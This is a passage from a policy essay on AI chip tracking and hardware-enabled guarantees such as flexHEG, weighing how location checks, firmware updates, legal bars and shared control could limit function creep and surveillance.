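Leaving data with companies gives some protection, because an official has to ask for it and the company can refuse or go to court. But the NSA still obtained call records in large numbers when phone companies held them. Unless a statute protected a chipmaker's records, police could also obtain them under their general powers, as they could with Singapore's contact-tracing data.

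Nvidia may also want the data for itself. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some customers buy its cheaper gaming chips and connect them to train AI, which breaks Nvidia's terms of service. Monitoring could help Nvidia stop this and sell those customers its more expensive chips. A system introduced to prevent smuggling could then also enforce Nvidia's prices.

### Could attackers use the check?

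The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the Act would make American chips less secure. The same chips would run in US military systems, hospitals and allied countries, so an attacker who found a flaw in the check might learn where those systems were. If the check could also disable smuggled chips, the attacker might be able to shut down legitimate ones. The group compares the plan to the Clipper chip, the government-designed encryption device of the 1990s.

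Supporters reply that the Clipper chip used special hardware to give the government access to private conversations, while a timing check needs only a software update and cannot read what the chip is processing. They are right about a timing check that does nothing else. The Clipper comparison fits much better for workload verification, which examines what the chip is doing, and for licences, which can stop it. The critics were also responding to the original bill, which included a study of ways to modify smuggled chips. The June 2026 amendment dropped that study.

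Even a simple check gives attackers another target, as Vodafone's unused interception function did in Greece. Sastry and colleagues also worry about leaks of commercial secrets. Some AI companies let only a few employees know how much computing a model used, because a competitor could use the figure to estimate the cost of copying it. A government office that collected these figures from every company would be a better target than any single company, so reports would be less risky if they contained less information.

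The security critics also expect foreign customers to turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. Supporters expect the reverse, because the US government could allow more exports if it could check where the chips went. Both effects are plausible. A buyer might accept a location check in return for access to better chips, but would have more reason to refuse a chip that a foreign government could switch off.

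### What if governments track too little?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries about the opposite mistake. Barnett thinks governments may one day conclude that they have to stop the training of dangerous AI, which would require finding most of the world's AI chips and moving the larger clusters into monitored data centres. If too many chips had been smuggled or scattered by then, governments could not recover them by passing a new law.

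Nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, so Barnett recommends acting early. New chips would have to prove their location to work, and governments would encourage small customers to rent computing instead of buying chips.

The argument for early tracking is strong because a later government can add safeguards to an existing record more easily than it can reconstruct years of unrecorded sales. The argument is weaker for making chips stop working when a check fails, because a reliable record of sales, timing checks and inspections would keep much of the same option open with less power over chip owners.

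Barnett's plan could also remove the main reason for thinking that chips differ from phones, which is that monitoring affects only a few large companies. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. At the fastest, it would need less than one. Monitors would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters to catch equally dangerous models.

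A model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on a few, so if somebody trained a catastrophically dangerous one, governments would have to watch very small clusters as well. Barnett also mentions asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic and regularly interviewing AI researchers about their work.

Barnett proposes early restraint partly to avoid the most intrusive of these measures. But each measure could follow from the last for a good reason, and a system designed for a few companies could end up covering thousands of small ones. Because Barnett has listed the later steps in advance, a legislature could decide at the start which ones it would refuse.

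### Flexible guarantees and rules that can change

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are a proposed hardware method for proving claims about how owners use their AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof case containing the AI chip and a second "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt the data and sign statements about it. If someone opens the case, the device erases its secret signing key.

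The processor can prove a claim without revealing the details behind it. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2×10^24, 3×10^24 and 4×10^24 FLOP to a training run. Their processors exchange signed receipts and add up the amounts to get 9×10^24 FLOP. The owner can then give a regulator a signed statement that the run used less than 10^25 FLOP, without disclosing the exact total.

FlexHEG devices could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a training run above a certain size. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the rules could require each processor to install a firmware update regularly, perhaps every three months, and to block the chip if it has not done so. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner, one government or a group of states.

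Updates help verification because a fixed check might soon become useless as engineers find security flaws and AI developers adopt new training methods. Updates would also let governments respond to a new danger without negotiating another treaty. But treaty negotiations give opponents a chance to object to a new use. If one agency controlled the updates, it could give every flexHEG chip a new monitoring task within three months, without replacing any equipment.

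David Dalrymple, who developed the original idea, wanted to prevent this with rules that restricted later rules, such as a ban on updates that would make the chips start reporting to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, conclude that early versions probably could not enforce such restrictions. Engineers would have to define a "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to recognise one, then write a permanent layer of firmware with no serious mistakes. Even if they succeeded, the people in charge might not agree to limit their own power.

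Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse". They think the best protection would be chips that only verify claims, with no forced updates. In their view, such chips would give governments no new power to coerce. This is a little too reassuring, because a government that can already demand records would gain more from doing so if the chip's signature made them hard to fake.

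AI analysis could also protect privacy. If a regulator needed detailed records, an AI agent might examine them inside a closed system and report only its conclusion, so fewer people would see the data.

### Limits built into the equipment

A narrow sensor is the most dependable limit, because officials cannot demand a measurement that the equipment never makes. Engineers would have to build that narrowness into a general-purpose chip, for example by having the chip delay its reply to a server that checks its location. A chip 50 kilometres from a server in Kuala Lumpur could answer after 15 milliseconds, which would prove only that it was within 1,500 kilometres of the server, but would still rule out China.

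Petrie and colleagues note that a timing check can be very precise if the server is close to the chip. An agency could therefore also learn more by adding servers, even if the chip's software and the law stayed the same. Mobile phones similarly made old Swedish surveillance powers more revealing. A law could prevent this by capping the precision that officials may seek.

Deletion would work well for the raw timings, which have little use once a chip has passed its check. Deleting the whole record would be harder, because if a chip disappears, investigators will want to know when and where it last replied, just as the FBI used old gun-check records to recover guns. Keeping only the latest successful check for each chip would preserve that information without building up a history.

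Deletion also works only if nobody has kept a copy. The FBI runs its gun checks in a system that auditors can inspect, but a chipmaker might already have sent its records to several agencies, so the deletion rule would have to cover those agencies as well.

### Limits written into law

A law barring other uses of the data would address the gap that let Singapore's police obtain contact-tracing data. Germany's experience suggests that such a law should explicitly forbid seizure under other laws, as its lorry-toll law does. Sastry and colleagues similarly recommend that, where possible, statutes limit what regulators can request. A less rigid law could follow the German reuse rule and allow data to be released only for investigations serious enough to justify collecting it again.

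A bar would be weakest in a national emergency, as happened with the US census in 1942. Chip tracking already has a national-security purpose, so a government could easily argue that a crisis required more of it. The bar would probably hold best against routine requests from tax officials, immigration officers and ordinary police.

Reporting thresholds need a way to change, but the right direction depends on their purpose. Ansari says the computing used to train the largest systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold equal to today's largest run would be a sixteenth of the largest run in two years. If the purpose is to watch the leading developers, the law could set the threshold at, for example, a tenth of the largest known run, and the number of companies covered might stay fairly steady.

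That formula would fail if the purpose were to catch a particular danger, because better algorithms would let developers create it with less computing. The threshold would then have to fall and cover more companies. Regular reviews would suit this case better than automatic indexing, since officials would have to explain why the danger justified the wider coverage. Sastry and colleagues propose reviewing thresholds at least once a year. The US government must review its list of controlled pathogens and toxins at least every two years.

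A sunset clause is also weaker when the monitoring is built into a chip, because the chip may keep the function for the rest of its working life after the law expires. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG device whose rules have expired could stop working or fall back to a restrictive set of basic rules. Companies that needed their chips might then lobby for a quick renewal. The clause would limit the government only if the chips worked normally, without monitoring, after the law expired.

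### Limits on the people in charge

Access logs would make misuse easier to find. Records of who searched Flock's network helped critics show how widely police were sharing data. Gomes proposes recording every licence, check and enforcement action in a log that nobody could alter unnoticed, and giving civil-society groups access to the logs and the right to challenge decisions.

Logs cannot stop an authorised person from making a bad decision, and they don't record what happens outside the system. If an agency downloads the chip records and searches its own copy, the original log will show one download instead of thousands of searches. FinCEN has this problem with its bulk data. A log would be much more useful if the law also banned bulk copies.

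Shared control could stop one government from changing the rules alone, but flexHEG does not guarantee shared control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses "international governance" to include action by a single state. Petrie and colleagues sketch a path that starts partly with American export controls and moves to international oversight later. Until then, other countries would rely on equipment that the United States controlled, as Iraq did in the 1990s.

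The choice of partners matters as much as the number. The Luca app's requirement for two approvals failed in Mainz because one of the partners was helping the police. Rival governments are less likely to cooperate in misuse. But a majority of states could outvote the others, as one did when it gave chemical-weapons inspectors the task of identifying attackers. Giving each state a veto would prevent that but could delay urgent security repairs.

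Shared control also lasts only while the rivals want it. Petrie and colleagues calculate that an agreement could hold if a cheat had at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, the race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and victory was worth less than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. A simplified sum gives almost the same break-even point. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, cheating is worth:

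*0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01*

If victory were worth twice as much as the existing balance, the result would be 1.35 and cheating would look attractive. Any country able to make its own chips could then leave the system by making some without the guarantee processor.

### Two location checks compared

The six dimensions used for the earlier cases can also show how easily a new system might widen. The two checks below are hypothetical, and no law bars using either for other purposes.

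In the periodic check, a server times a reply from each chip once a month. The chipmaker stores the result and reports failures to the Commerce Department. The check is separate from any software that measures performance, and it cannot stop the chip.

In the always-on check, the chip works only while a guarantee processor keeps confirming the chip's location. One government agency controls the firmware and issues compulsory updates every three months.

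The scores are judgements about what widening would require. A score of 0 means it would require new equipment, 1 means it would require a new law or published rule, and 2 means one company or agency could decide on it alone.

| Dimension | Periodic check | Always-on check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | 2 | 2 | The chipmaker or the agency could adopt a new use |
| Users | 2 | 2 | Either could share its records |
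| People covered | 2 | 2 | The chipmaker could add older chips by software; the agency could start monitoring people who rent chips |
| Data collected | 0 | 2 | A more precise location would need more servers; an update could add workload data |
| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | Commerce would need a rule to change what chipmakers must report; the agency could lower a limit by update |
| Safeguards | 2 | 2 | Either could weaken its own policy |
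| Total | 9 | 12 | |

The periodic check scores badly on four dimensions even though a company holds the data. Company policy can change quickly, as it did when Nvidia made its tracking tool compulsory for some customers. The totals probably understate the difference between the designs, because the data each one collects limits the damage that new users can do. An official who gained access to the periodic check's records would learn roughly where a chip was last month, whereas the always-on check might also show what the chip's owner was training.

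A law that fixed all six dimensions and required legislation for any change would reduce every 2 to a 1. The totals would then be 5 and 6, so the two systems would look almost equally safe. The design would matter again if Congress suspended the law in a crisis, because the agency could add workload monitoring to the always-on chips at the next update, while the periodic check would still measure only distance.

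The always-on check would stop smugglers better than the monthly one. With a monthly check, a stolen chip could run for weeks before anyone noticed, and it would keep running even after they did. Someone who shares Barnett's fears might reasonably accept more risk of function creep to get a chip that stops when it leaves its permitted area.

Removing the compulsory updates would narrow the gap. The agency would then need the owner's consent or a new law to collect more data or lower a limit, so the always-on check would score 1 on both dimensions and 10 overall. But owners could then refuse security fixes as well as new monitoring, and a smuggler would have a strong reason to keep an old version with a known flaw.
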